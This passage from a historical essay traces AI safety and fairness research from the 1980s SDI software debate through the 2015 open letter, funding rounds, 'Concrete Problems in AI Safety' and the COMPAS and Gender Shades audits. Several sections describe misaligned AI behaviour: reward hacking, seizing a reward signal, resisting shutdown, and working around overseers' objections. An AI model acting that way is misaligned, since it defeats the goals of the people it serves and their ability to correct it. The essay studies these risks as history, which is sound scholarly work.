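Borning thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles during the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, and that an isolated computer error was probably not a primary risk. He feared a combination of errors during a crisis, when officers would be less willing to dismiss a warning and each side would react to the other's preparations. SDI's director had suggested putting important parts of the system under automatic control only during a crisis, which Borning considered the worst possible time for an accident. His evidence supports keeping people involved in the decision better than it supports the view that existing computers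 were about to start a war.

### The Eastport reply

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, reached a different conclusion. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) stated that the necessary software was within reach of technologies that "could be developed within the next several years". The panel agreed with Parnas about much of the difficulty. It called battle management the paramount problem in strategic defense and accepted inflexible limits on how complex and reliable software could become. It also rejected designing the weapons and sensors first and writing software to control them afterward.

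Their solution was to redesign the whole system so that its parts depended less on tight coordination. This would simplify the software and reduce the damage from a single failure. It would also let engineers test a small part of the system and infer how the full system would perform, which directly answered the claim that nobody could test it.

Borning replied that a battle station working largely alone would have to do the whole system's job, so its software would still be extremely complex. The stations would also affect one another, because they would need to share data to tell warheads from decoys, and the noise from a warhead destroyed by one station could confuse another's sensors. The Eastport group's inference holds only if such interactions are small or well understood, and Borning thought only realistic battle conditions could show whether they were. The group dealt well with the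 problem of size, but its answer to the problem of testing was weaker.

The two sides also judged SDI by different standards. Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and Parnas judged SDI by that goal. The Eastport group thought the first versions would be useful if they made Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, and did not expect them to be nearly perfect. A defense that let many warheads through could meet the group's standard while falling far short of Reagan's. As Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, the United States never built the system, so neither side's prediction was tested in practice.

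### Members, money and journals

CPSR grew to 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members by 1988 or 1989. It published a newsletter, toured the country with a slide show about computers in war, and from 1987 sponsored a conference on the social effects of advanced computing. Members' dues and foundations funded this work, but the foundation money ran out as the Cold War ended. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new online rights group, helped arrange a $275,000 gift, the largest in CPSR's history, which the donors reserved for work on online civil liberties. Finn and DuPont found that CPSR's older subjects almost disappeared from the next issue of its newsletter, although some leaders still wanted to work on the reliability of military systems.

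This case offers better evidence than anything in the expert-systems case that a claim about AI's current phase directed attention, because the critics named the programs they were answering. Parnas wrote his essays while serving on SDI's panel, and Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote specifically about Strategic Computing. But CPSR's members had worried about computers and nuclear war since 1981, so the two programs gave an existing fear a more specific target. The programs also had very large budgets, so it's impossible to say whether people would have reacted as strongly to the claims alone.

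Judging by where the main papers appeared, little of this work seems to have reached AI conferences. Smith wrote his paper for a congress of physicians opposed to nuclear war and published it in a newsletter on computers and society. Parnas's essays came out in *American Scientist* and then in *Communications of the ACM*, a general computer science journal that also published Borning. Ornstein's one-page *Social dimensions of reliability of complex systems* (1984) appeared in the proceedings of a general computing conference. AI researchers did discuss the subject informally. In *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, for example, Newman (1984) posted a report on the program's budget to an online AI newsgroup with his own comment.

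One reason was that the argument applied to any complex program, so it belonged at least as much to software engineering as to AI. It also ended in advice not to build a system, so Parnas and Borning mainly gave AI researchers a reason to decline a contract. People testing rule bases in the same years could offer those researchers a tool to improve.

Money probably mattered too. Teachers of a 1987 course on military computing at the University of California, Irvine, wrote *Computing, research, and war*, which also appeared in *Communications of the ACM*. They pointed out that the military had paid for most American AI research since around 1960. Their course depended on teaching funds and a grant from an institute that studied global conflict. They wrote that computer science departments did not count such work as "mainstream", and that people who pursued it had trouble finding jobs and winning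 promotion. They had a personal stake in saying so, but Finn and DuPont also found that some CPSR members had lost opportunities because of military funding and that a major computing conference had refused the group a booth.

### Unreliable software and capable software

Critics in the 1980s feared losing control to software that was too limited for its job, while many later researchers have feared losing control to software that is very good at its job. Both fears start from the gap between what people want and what they manage to specify. Smith illustrated this gap with a chain of instructions. The public wants peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defense, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and eventually a technician has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do exactly what the technician intended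 without contributing to peace. An article in HSToday, a homeland security publication, described the later concern in similar terms, as the risk that an AI system could follow its programming exactly and reach its objective in a harmful way nobody had anticipated.

Greater capability can make unreliable software safer, but it may make a system with the wrong objective more dangerous. The 1960 warning system would have been safer if it had known about the moon and Khrushchev's whereabouts. When the objective is wrong, a more capable system may find more effective ways to pursue it. The two dangers also require different safeguards. A few officers with telephones and three minutes to think could deal with a faulty chip, because the chip did not adapt to their checks. They would be much less use against a system that could predict their objections and work around them.

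The 1980s fear of unreliable military software persists. Tadjdeh's *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a fictional scenario from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in which US commanders rely on a new missile defense system that can launch interceptors by itself. The disaster begins with a false alarm about missile launches.

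## From the 2009 AAAI panel to the 2015 open letter

In 2008 the AAAI, the society that had hosted the debate about an AI winter, convened a panel on AI's long-term future. The panelists mostly disagreed with people outside the field who feared that AI would become too capable to control. Six years after they met, eight of the 25 panelists were among the prominent signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which described research on keeping AI beneficial as "both important and timely".

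### The panel's judgment in 2009

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the AAAI's president, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng among the other members. Both later argued publicly against fears of superhuman AI. Nineteen members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference center in California where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

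In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), welcomed the symbolism of meeting at Asilomar but thought AI's situation was very different from that of the biologists who met there in 1975. The biologists had recently learned to modify genetic material and had paused some of their experiments. AI had progressed steadily, and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Horvitz and Selman saw faster growth in real-world applications, some of them large, and in toolkits that let developers outside research use advanced methods. They therefore described AI as spreading quickly without becoming dramatically more capable.

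The panel worked in three groups. One examined popular hopes and fears, including an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Its members doubted that this would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and they recommended explaining to the public why scientists were not worried. They also saw value in research on understanding and verifying how complex systems might behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly, so that its likelihood and dangers would be easier to judge.

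Another group, which looked at shorter-term problems, recommended research on privacy, on machines that could explain their reasoning, and on smooth transfers of control between machines and people. It also wanted researchers to prepare for malicious software that could learn about its victims and act against them in secret, although the panelists knew of no such case. They were willing to study a danger before it appeared, so they can't have doubted an intelligence explosion only because it was in the future. The last group considered law and ethics, such as who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and what happens when a machine seems to care about someone but has no feelings.

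Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about the radical outcomes but gave no count of opinions, so the phrase could describe near unanimity or a modest majority.

Horvitz thought that one panel could not deal with all these subjects. In early 2014 he proposed a permanent program to Stanford University, which accepted it that June. Under the plan, described in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), a new group of experts would report on AI's effects every five years. Loss of control was one of eighteen suggested topics. Horvitz wanted researchers to study how it might happen and how to prevent it, but he also hoped they might calm people by showing that it was infeasible. He expected delays in putting useful AI into hospitals, schools and cars to remain a bigger problem than most of the dangers people had raised. His plan preceded the open letter by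 about a year, so some interest in studying loss of control already existed at the center of the field.

### Small groups outside academic AI

Most of the sustained work on loss of control in these years took place outside AI departments. At Oxford, Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, where philosophers and others had studied threats to humanity's long-term future since 2005. In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute, shifted from public outreach to the mathematics of how an ideal reasoning machine should make decisions. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

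MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had little money. In 2014 MIRI's research budget was roughly $950,000, and the Institute had roughly $800,000 for its broad work on strategy, only part of which concerned AI. AI Impacts, a smaller project, tried to work out when machines might match people and what would follow. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced grants of $8,700 and $49,310, which together would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

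These groups nevertheless had a large influence on the 2015 agenda. Its long-term half cites six technical reports from MIRI, and one of the agenda's three authors, Daniel Dewey, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in a post named after a private donor. The research behind this part of the agenda came before the public claim that AI had entered a new phase.

### What changed researchers' minds

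Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from 2015, that at the time of the 2009 panel his colleagues generally thought AI's effects deserved careful study but not urgent action, and that the warnings from outside were alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years of effort. Researchers had already developed methods for planning, reasoning and making decisions, but these methods needed a description of the world, which robots could not supply because they could not really see or hear. His example was Stanley, Stanford's self-driving car of 2005, which he said drove around "blind". Once a system could recognize the objects in front of it, engineers could connect it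 to decades of work on deciding what to do about them, so a breakthrough in one part of AI could make many other parts useful at once.

Selman credited much of the improvement to deep learning. Its central ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Hardly anyone had predicted the result, and many researchers had abandoned neural networks. Selman also pointed to large human-labeled datasets, engineering teams such as the one behind IBM's Watson, and commercial investment on an unprecedented scale.

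This is the most direct evidence for a common cause. If better perception both alarmed researchers and attracted companies, interest in safety would probably have grown without any letter. But the evidence is one man's impression of his colleagues, not a survey, and he had signed the letter.

Selman also admitted that researchers who now expected human-level AI did not agree on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain their experiments and ban some of them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed much of the same technology as the drones. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, either by proving limits on their behavior or by adding a separate module to monitor them as they ran. The second idea resembles Rushby's separate checker for the aircraft-loading program.

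### The Puerto Rico meeting

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks about AI's future. Tallinn, who had also co-founded the institute, paid for the meeting. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the meeting led to the open letter, a document on research priorities, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk.

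The letter was mild enough for people with very different views to sign. It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not superintelligence or extinction. The prominent signatories listed by the Future of Life Institute include Bostrom and MIRI's staff, but also Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Etzioni, who later criticized Bostrom. A signature is therefore evidence that someone supported research on making AI robust and beneficial, but very little evidence of how dangerous they thought AI was.

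It is hard to measure a change of opinion by comparing the letter with the panel's report, because Horvitz and Selman summarized the views of a group that included people who disagreed, while only supporters signed the letter. The eight panelists among the prominent signatories could have endorsed all of it in 2009 without giving up their doubts about an intelligence explosion.

### From the new phase to a research agenda

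The letter and the priorities paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave the same argument for why the research was timely. AI methods for tasks such as recognizing speech and images had become good enough to sell. Once a product makes money, even small improvements in performance can be worth a great deal, so companies invest more in research, which produces further improvements. AI's effects on society were therefore likely to grow, and researchers should work on making those effects good as well as making AI more capable.

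This argument directly supports research on AI's near-term effects. It gives weaker support to research on superhuman machines, because investment in better speech recognition might never lead to such machines. Russell and his co-authors therefore gave a separate reason for the long-term work in the Future of Life Institute's priorities paper. They argued that it deserved modest funding if there was a non-negligible chance that AI would surpass people at most mental tasks in the foreseeable future, just as people insure their homes without expecting them to burn down. They also warned against confident dismissals, recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

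The insurance argument did not depend on AI having entered a new phase, so someone could have made it in 2009. It also has two weaknesses. Rutherford's mistake shows that experts can be too pessimistic about a technology, but AI experts had a long record of being too optimistic, and Horvitz and Selman had noted that progress disappointed people who remembered earlier hopes. More importantly, an insurance policy pays out if the house burns down, but research done decades early might be useless, so a small chance of disaster justifies it only if it has a reasonable chance of helping.

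Russell and his co-authors presented their agenda as a continuation of the panel's work and quoted its interim report at length. The quotation includes the panel's skepticism about an intelligence explosion, but an ellipsis in that sentence omits its skepticism about large-scale loss of control. A reader who saw only the quotation would think the panel took that danger more seriously than it did.

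### Four problems on both lists

The short-term priorities began with economics, a subject the panel's interim report had barely touched. Researchers were to study which jobs machines would take over and when, how AI might disrupt finance and other markets, which policies could limit the damage, and whether measures such as GDP would still reflect people's welfare. The legal and ethical priorities came next and covered liability for self-driving cars, how such cars should weigh a small risk of injury against the certainty of property damage, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the duties of computer scientists. The short-term list ended with four technical problems, which also made up the entire long-term list.

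| Problem | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proving that a self-driving car obeys safety constraints | Proving that a system stays safe as it repeatedly modifies itself |
| Validity: can it meet them and still behave badly? | Stating correctly what a cleaning robot should achieve | Getting a very capable system to learn what people value |
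| Security: can someone manipulate it? | Protecting AI in critical roles from cyberattacks | Containing a system that might itself try to do harm |
| Control: can people correct it while it runs? | Returning control of a car to its driver | Building a system that does not resist being shut down |

Engineers had already asked about the verification and validity of expert systems, in almost the same words. Yet Russell and his co-authors cited no verification research from the expert-system workshops of the 1980s and 1990s. They cited newer work, such as a mathematically checked operating-system kernel and methods for proving properties of robots and other physical systems. This suggests that they took the distinction between verification and validity from software engineering in general, and that the rule-checking research had little direct influence on them.

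"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", which accompanied the 2015 open letter, gives the typical form of a verification result as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still fail in two ways. The assumptions φ may be false, as when the designers of the 1960 missile warning system did not account for radar reflections from the moon. Or the requirements ψ may be wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to pick up as much dirt as possible can repeatedly empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt, so its designers should have required a clean floor instead. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

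Requirements are even harder to write for a system that acts in many areas of life. People can't write down everything they value, and even a complete formal version of the law would fail, because legislators expect human judges to interpret it sensibly. Russell and his co-authors therefore suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. They also warned that a very capable system trained to earn a reward might seize control of the reward signal instead of doing the task.

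Some long-term problems had no short-term counterpart. One concerns a machine that will replace itself with an improved version only if it can prove that the new version is safe. If both versions reason with the same formal rules, the obvious proof requires the machine to show that those rules never prove anything false. It can't, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength can't prove its own consistency. Another problem is keeping control of a system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task. Such a system has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then fail to complete the task, whereas a car has no reason to prevent its driver from taking the wheel. Researchers call a system that accepts correction "corrigible".

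Still, the overlap between the lists made it easier for mainstream researchers to join. Someone who worked on predicting when a classifier would fail could contribute to problems on both without taking a position on superintelligence.

### The 2015 and 2018 grants

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes Musk explaining his donation by pointing to the people who had signed the letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This is better evidence that a public statement led to funding than anything from the 1980s, because the donor gave it as his reason. But he was already concerned about AI and had signed the letter too. He also cited the researchers' standing, not their description of AI's phase, so the letter may have mattered mainly by making an existing worry respectable.

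The institute based its call for proposals on the priorities document. About 300 applicants asked for $105 million, and the institute announced 37 grants on July 1, 2015. Its totals for the round vary between $6.5 million and $7.1 million, but the amounts in its list add up to $6.70 million.

The table sorts the grants listed in the 2015 report and in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) by title. A grant counts as near-term if its title mentions a subject found only on the priorities paper's short-term list, such as law, ethics, weapons, finance or jobs. It counts as long-term if its title mentions a subject found only on the long-term list, such as learning human values or self-referential reasoning, or if it mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can. All other grants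 go under "both or unclear". These include projects on verification, security and control, which appear on both lists, and projects whose titles are too vague to place.

| Round | Near-term | Long-term | Both or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9 grants, $1.40 million | 6 grants, $0.98 million | 22 grants, $4.33 million | 37 grants, $6.70 million |
| 2018 | 2 grants, $0.48 million | 5 grants, $0.90 million | 3 grants, $0.62 million | 10 grants, $2.00 million |

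Judged by grant titles, long-term work rose from 15% of the money in 2015 to 45%. Much of this increase depends on how one grant is classified. In 2015 Bostrom received $1.5 million for a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence", a title that doesn't indicate what period the center would study. Counting the center as long-term because of his other work would raise the 2015 share to 37%.

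The project descriptions show that other grants also don't fit the category their titles suggest. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, AI Impacts studied human-level AI, "Experience-based AI" concerned machines that improve themselves, and a grant on "decision-relevant uncertainty" was about how to prepare for superintelligence. The 2018 title "Governance of AI Programme" sounds near-term, but the abstract in the institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* is about AGI. Moving these four grants and Bostrom's center to the long-term column puts the long-term share at 42% for 2015 and 59% for 2018. The share still rises, but by much less than the titles suggest.

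Some of the shift came directly from the competition's rules. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute had planned to spend the rest of Musk's money on whichever areas proved most promising, but its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* was limited to research on making AGI more robust or beneficial. One of the winning projects was still about robot arms and self-driving cars that learn the preferences of the people around them. Its results might help with AGI, but a count based on the competition's name would classify research on fairly ordinary robots as long-term work.

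The 2015 grants also fit poorly with Selman's account of what had alarmed his colleagues. Deep learning was the main technical reason for their alarm, yet only one of the 37 grant titles mentions a deep network. That project, on predicting when such a network will be wrong, received $121,642, less than 2% of the money.

Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had followed the selection closely and noticed the same gap. It suspected that the process had discouraged some leading researchers. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants thought a grant that small hardly justified the long application. Applicants from leading institutions withdrew several strong proposals between rounds. The letter helped attract money for safety research, but small grants and a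 rushed timetable affected which technology that research examined.

### Open Philanthropy's spending, 2015 to 2017

Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety came to $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. The annual total grew by a factor of 36 in two years, but each year's figure depends heavily on a single grant.

Open Philanthropy's entire 2015 total was a $1,186,000 contribution to the Future of Life Institute's competition. The $6.70 million in the table already includes this contribution, so adding the two funders' totals would count it twice. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after the letter, and decided to contribute when it saw that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals. It thought that without its contribution the competition would almost certainly have rejected the extra projects, although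 some might have found money elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy also found people through the competition. Dewey, who had co-written the priorities paper, helped the institute run the competition and then, as Open Philanthropy later noted, became Open Philanthropy's program officer for risks from advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who helped Open Philanthropy review the first applications, later co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The letter may have influenced later funding as much through these people as through what readers learned from it about AI's phase.

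Most of the 2016 total was a grant of about $5.6 million to a new center at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, another co-author of the priorities paper. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old. Without that grant, the 2017 total would have been $13.2 million, about twice that of 2016. OpenAI was to receive $10 million a year for three years, so the jump in 2017 is partly because grants are recorded in the year they are awarded.

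It is even less clear how much of the $30 million paid for safety research. The grant, the largest item in the early record of safety funding, was for general support, and most of OpenAI's work at the time was on "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research", according to Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). The grant also gave Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board, where he would help oversee its safety and governance work.

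## Machine learning in products: accident research and fairness research, 2014 to 2020

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Science and Technology Council in October 2016, attributed two concerns to AI's move toward broader deployment. Fairness was a concern where AI made consequential decisions about people, and safety was a concern where it controlled physical equipment.

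Researchers were already working on both accidents and fairness, mostly in separate groups, and the groups justified their work with much the same claim about AI's current phase. The organizers of Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) announced that AI development had "reached a threshold of practicability" and was appearing in everything from vehicles to health care. A year later, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) wrote in the *AI Now 2017 Report*, a study of AI's social effects, that AI technologies were "being adopted widely".

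### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Accident researchers got much of their vocabulary from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), written by six people at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper defines an accident as a case in which a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, or may know the right one but lack the resources to check it often, or the system may learn badly even with the right objective. The paper derives five research problems from these causes and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

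A cleaning robot causes a negative side effect when it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to the dirt and its reward covers only cleaning. A designer can add a penalty for broken vases but can't list everything the robot should leave alone. A more general solution is to penalize change itself, for example in proportion to how far the room is from its starting state. But such a robot would also try to stop people from changing the room. The penalty can avoid this by comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had stayed still, although staying still isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

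*Reward hacking.* A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes instead of cleaning. Amodei and colleagues also imagined a designer who notices that a clean office usually goes with heavy use of bleach, and so rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot may then pour it down the drain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They suggested defenses that included combining several rewards and setting "trip wires", weaknesses deliberately added to the system to reveal whether it exploits them.

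*Scalable oversight.* A person could judge the robot's work well by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody can do this after every training run. The robot must therefore learn from a few careful judgments and many signs that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The proposed first experiment was to give a program its reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple task and see whether it learned almost as quickly as it did when rewarded on every attempt.

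*Safe exploration.* A learning system has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Engineers can let it explore in a simulator, or only in situations from which it can recover.

Distributional shift occurs when engineers train a system on examples from one distribution, *p₀*, and use it on another, *p\**. For example, a robot trained in factories may use harsh chemicals in an office and predict with high confidence that it is doing well. If the right answer for any given input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, engineers can correct for the shift by giving each training example *x* the weight *p\**(*x*)/*p₀*(*x*). If noisy recordings make up 5% of a speech system's training data but 50% of its inputs in use, each noisy example gets a weight of ten. Nobody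 can test whether the right answers have stayed the same without labeled examples from the new setting, so the system could fail without anyone noticing.

Several of these problems came from small groups that had worked on superhuman AI. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had already studied machines that tamper with their own reward and machines designed to have little impact on the world. Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence could make discussion of accidents needlessly speculative. They turned the worries into experiments that researchers could run with a simulated room and a standard learning algorithm, and expected the results to help with both short-term and long-term risks. Paul Christiano, one of the six, had support from a 2015 Future of Life Institute grant, so money raised after the open letter helped pay for this change of approach.

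"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was less closely tied to existing products than its title suggests. Amodei and colleagues cited growing deployment, but they accepted that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the day, or that engineers could fix it without much harm. Their case for urgency rested mostly on trends toward less human control, more complex environments and agents that learn by trial and error. They also thought that systems that only make recommendations, such as speech systems, typically had limited potential for harm. Fairness researchers were studying systems of this kind, which produced scores for a judge or doctor to read before deciding.

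### From a workshop in Montreal to two audits

On December 12, 2014, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Earlier that year, a White House report on "big data" had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and had called for technical experts to help prevent this. "Our workshop takes up this call", the organizers wrote in NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. They asked how to define fairness formally, how to make classifiers both accurate and easy to interpret, and how to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy.

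This is unusually direct evidence that a government statement about how people were using a technology led to a research meeting. The research had started earlier, since Hardt had co-written a paper on formal fairness in 2012. The workshop brought together people who had been working separately. One participant recalled in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that she knew of nobody else interested in these questions when she left her job in 2011 to study them. In Montreal she met people from law, computer science and policy.

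Hardt gave a simple example of how discrimination can arise without prejudice. A website trains a program to detect false names. Invented names are often unusual, so the program learns to flag any first name that appears only once in the data. This works well for most people, but the program will often flag the real names of people from a small ethnic group with its own names. The minority can suffer most of the errors even when the program is accurate overall and the data represents the population correctly.

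In May 2016 Julia Angwin and three colleagues at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published *Machine Bias*, the audit that made the subject famous. It examined COMPAS, a commercial program that estimated how likely a defendant was to commit another crime and did not use race as an input. Some judges saw its scores when they set bail or chose a sentence. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new charges over the next two years. Among defendants with no new charge, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people. Among those who did face a new charge, it had given a low score to 28.0% of Black people and 47.7% of white people.

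Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score indicated a similar risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's data largely supported this. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white later faced a new charge.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) how both sides could be right. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Then, for any program and any group,

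FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose PPV is 60% and FNR is 35% in both groups. In the Broward data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants faced a new charge. With those values of *p*, the formula gives false alarm rates of 45% and 28%. When the groups' rates of reoffending differ, only a program that makes no mistakes can equalize all three measures. Someone therefore has to make a value judgment about which inequality matters least.

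ProPublica's comparison also depended on its use of new charges to measure reoffending. Charges reflect whom the police catch as well as who commits crimes. If the police watched Black neighborhoods more closely, the records would overstate the difference between the groups.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It appeared in the proceedings (PMLR) of the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, which grew out of the workshop. Buolamwini and Gebru found that light-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing set of test photographs and about 86% of another. They built a more balanced set from pictures of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and labeled each face by skin type. They then tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company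 Face++ on it.

The products had overall error rates of about 6%, 12% and 10%. For darker-skinned women, the rates were 20.8%, 34.7% and 34.5%, while none exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. If the companies trained their products on similarly unbalanced photographs, these errors would be an example of what Amodei and colleagues called distributional shift.

The audit probably changed the products. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a paper published in 2019, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 17.0% at IBM and 4.1% at Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. General progress in face analysis would not easily explain why the companies in the first audit had lower rates.

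Auditing became a regular part of the field. ACM FAT*'s *Program Schedule* (2020) lists sessions on audits and on sensitive attributes such as race, along with a workshop on putting ethics research into practice. The conference then took its present name, FAccT.

### The meetings of 2016

The White House's science office held five public workshops between May and July 2016. The machine-learning conferences ICML and NIPS each held a safety workshop that year, both titled "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild".

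| Meeting | Main themes | Hosts, organizers or sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| FAT/ML at NIPS, December 2014 | Discrimination, interpretability, compliance | Barocas and Hardt |
| White House, Seattle, May 24 | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| White House, Washington, June 7 | Social good | AAAI, Computing Community Consortium |
| White House, Palo Alto, June 23 | Emerging topics, benefits to society | Stanford University |
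| Reliable Machine Learning at ICML, New York, June 23 | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring | Six researchers, two of them from MIRI |
| White House, Pittsburgh, June 28 | Safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| White House, New York, July 7 | Inequality, labor, health, ethics | National Economic Council, New York University |
| Reliable Machine Learning at NIPS, Barcelona, December | Robustness, awareness of change, adaptation, monitoring | Five university researchers; CSER as co-sponsor |

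According to the National Science and Technology Council, fairness and accountability came up repeatedly at the meetings in Seattle, Washington and New York, while the meeting in Pittsburgh was mostly about safety. The New York symposium, AI Now, was about AI's effects over the next five to ten years. Kate Crawford, one of its chairs, described its subjects as "the structural issues of the present" (NYU Law, *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*, 2016). Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* from Pittsburgh include talks by officials from DARPA and from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research office, and by engineers from Uber and the car-parts maker ZF. Dario Amodei, Eric Horvitz and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute spoke at a technical meeting the day before the Pittsburgh event.

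Technology companies employed people on both sides of the division. Horvitz and Crawford both worked at Microsoft, while Amodei and Crawford's co-chair, Meredith Whittaker, both worked at Google. The two sides differed more clearly in the outside institutions involved. Law schools and economic officials helped host meetings where fairness was prominent, and groups concerned with human extinction helped organize or sponsor the two conference workshops on safety.

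The two fields' workshops overlapped more in their technical questions than in who was invited. In *CfP*, the call for papers for the ICML workshop, Steinhardt (2016) asked how people could meaningfully monitor and correct large machine-learning systems, which is close to what fairness researchers meant by accountability. FAT/ML's organizers had asked whether a classifier would stay accurate once the public knew which signals it used. That is a version of Goodhart's law, because people who know the signals can imitate them. Yet Steinhardt's examples of high-stakes uses were self-driving cars and surgical assistants, while FAT/ML's were employment and policing.

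The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge counted 29 safety papers at the NIPS workshop. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) picked out six papers from the whole conference as relevant to long-term safety. One, by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, let a program learn from limited human feedback, much as Amodei and colleagues had proposed six months earlier in *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and colleagues had thanked Finn for discussions, so the idea may have spread through conversation before their paper came out. Two others were on safe exploration, which already had a large literature. *Concrete Problems* gave such work a common list of topics, but some of that work would have appeared without it.

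The federal officials quoted the paper's list of five problems almost in full, and wrote that fairness and safety were "related" at a technical level. In both cases, engineers try to prevent unintended behavior and gather evidence that justifies confidence. But the officials recommended that agencies using AI for decisions about individuals make sure it was effective and fair, and separately that professional societies develop AI safety engineering. They thought superhuman AI should have little influence on current policy, although they supported research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) welcomed that support and called the result "very promising".

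### One hospital algorithm, two descriptions

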